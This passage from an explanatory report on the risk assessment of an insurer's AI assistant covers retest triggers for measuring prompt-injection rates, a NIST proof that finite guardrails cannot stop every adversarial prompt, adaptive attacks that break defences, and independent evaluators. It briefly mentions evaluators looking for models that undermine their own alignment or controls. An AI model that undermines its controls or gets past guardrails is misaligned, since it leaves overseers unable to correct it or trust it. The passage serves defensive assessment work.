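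The ARIA pilot has a similar case. Field testers of the TV guide were asked whether it had revealed spoilers, and their typical answer gave a risk score of 0. Annotators scored guardrail violations in the same kind of testing at 3.26. A viewer who hasn't finished a series may not recognise a spoiler. The annotators' definition was also broader, because it covered withheld information as well as spoilers.

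If two sources do estimate the same quantity, the insurer can check whether chance explains the gap between them. The multiplication gave an estimate of four successful injections a month. If a full check of the ledger found 30, chance could not explain the difference, and either there are far more attempts than estimated from the detector or real attackers are better than the testers. No evidence would support the average of the two figures, 17.

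While it investigates, the insurer can act on the worse figure, as NIST does in taking the maximum, if the precaution causes little disruption, such as halving the refund limit for two weeks. Withdrawing the assistant because of eight odd prompts about hamburgers would be too disruptive if hundreds of field tests had gone well.

### What should trigger a retest

An expiry date catches slow changes that nobody notices. Other changes should end an entry's validity at once:

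| Event | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|
| New model or system prompt | All entries |
| New filter or detector | Planted test attacks and planned red-team attempts |
| New tool or higher refund limit | Red-team attempts and the cost of each harm |
| New product or a different mix of customers | Sampled reviews of conversations |
| Newly published attack technique | Red-team attempts that use it |
| Confirmed failure of a kind that an entry had treated as negligible | That entry, and any others that used the same method |

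A supplier may change a model without telling its customers, so the insurer also needs a trigger for retesting based on its own data. Suppose reviewers read a random 500 answers each week and normally find about 3.9% unsupported, or 19 or 20 answers. If the insurer set the retest limit at a count that chance alone would exceed one week in 20, it would run two or three needless retests a year. A limit of 33 answers, about three standard deviations above the average, would cause a false alarm less than once in five years, but a modest decline in quality could go unnoticed for some weeks.

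### NIST's mathematical argument for continuous updating

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that it says supports moving from "one and done" security to continuous monitoring and updating. NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev adapted Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules of a certain kind can prove every true statement. Vassilev concludes that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

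Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, assumes that guardrails work by computation and are finite in number, and that the possible prompts are unlimited. The argument runs as follows:

1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text.
2. A checker $C(T,p)$ returns 1 only if $T$ is true and $p$ is a proof of $T$ that it can verify.
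3. Let $T$ be the statement "every program that outputs the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". Only finitely many programs are shorter than that, so $T$ is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
4. Now imagine a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all proofs, and outputs the first $x$ for which the checker verifies $T$. Writing $n$ into the program takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits, so for large $n$ the whole program is shorter than $n$ bits.
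5. If the program ever produced an $x$, a short program would have output a prompt that supposedly has no short program. That is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify $T$, even where it is true.

A second theorem covers real models, which accept prompts of limited length. Vassilev points out that these limits are too large for anyone to test every prompt that fits.

This result supports a weaker conclusion about guardrails than the announcement suggests. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful, and the proof uses prompts that the policy already blocks. A guardrail can refuse a request without proving anything about program length. One that refused every prompt would let no attack through, though it would be useless. To show that every useful guardrail lets some attack through, the argument would need another premise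 about which harmless prompts the guardrail must allow.

Experiments support the practical conclusion better than the theorem does. For example, Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break most of the 12 defences they studied. Even if the theorem holds in full, it shows only that some successful prompt exists. It gives no success rate and no method of finding the prompt, as Vassilev acknowledges, so it is no reason to raise or lower the insurer's 2%.

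Vassilev recommends constant red teaming, regular updates to the guardrails, and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. NIST describes the aim as making a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. For the insurer, that depends on how quickly it notices an attack as well as how hard the attack is to develop. Suppose a fraudster needs nine hours to find an invoice that works and can then submit 40 a day, earning £18 from each. The fraudster earns £2,160 if the insurer takes three days to notice, but only about £60 if it notices within two hours, and may not think that worth another nine hours' work.

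### How independent the assessor is

The people who built the assistant have reasons to judge borderline cases leniently, and so, to a lesser degree, does the insurer's own audit team. AI developers have recently tried ways of giving outsiders access, and these arrangements show which terms matter.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of the evaluator METR access similar to that of its own staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the requirements for evaluators, who shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but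 it can require redactions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what is missing, which is an advantage over a report with undisclosed redactions, but they still have to trust METR's reading of evidence that it describes as open to several interpretations.

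OpenAI's arrangement, announced in November, is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The protocols cover the scope of each assessment, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that they may publicly explain the limits of their work. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

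OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the assessors credible but agrees that the access falls short of the promise. Restricted access limits the claims that an assessment can support. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

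Control over publication and funding is still disputed. Both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

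A pilot in Singapore is closer to an insurer's situation, because an insurer won't have evaluators based in its offices. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes how 17 organisations each had their applications tested by one or two specialist firms from a pool of 16. Almost all the applications were already in use, mostly with people overseeing them.

The insurer could hire such a firm for a small job with strict terms. The firm draws its own sample from the ledger, its fee doesn't depend on the result, and it may tell the insurer's auditors about anything the insurer asks it to leave out. It also has to judge the refunds itself, because rerunning the insurer's detector would repeat the detector's mistakes. Suppose the firm rechecks a random 100 of the 194 refunds that the insurer's handlers approved in November and finds that three were undeserved. That suggests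 about six undeserved refunds among the 194, which doubles the handlers' count for the full sample of 200. The estimated loss rises from £860 to nearly £1,700 a month, and under the rule from October, employees then have to approve every refund.
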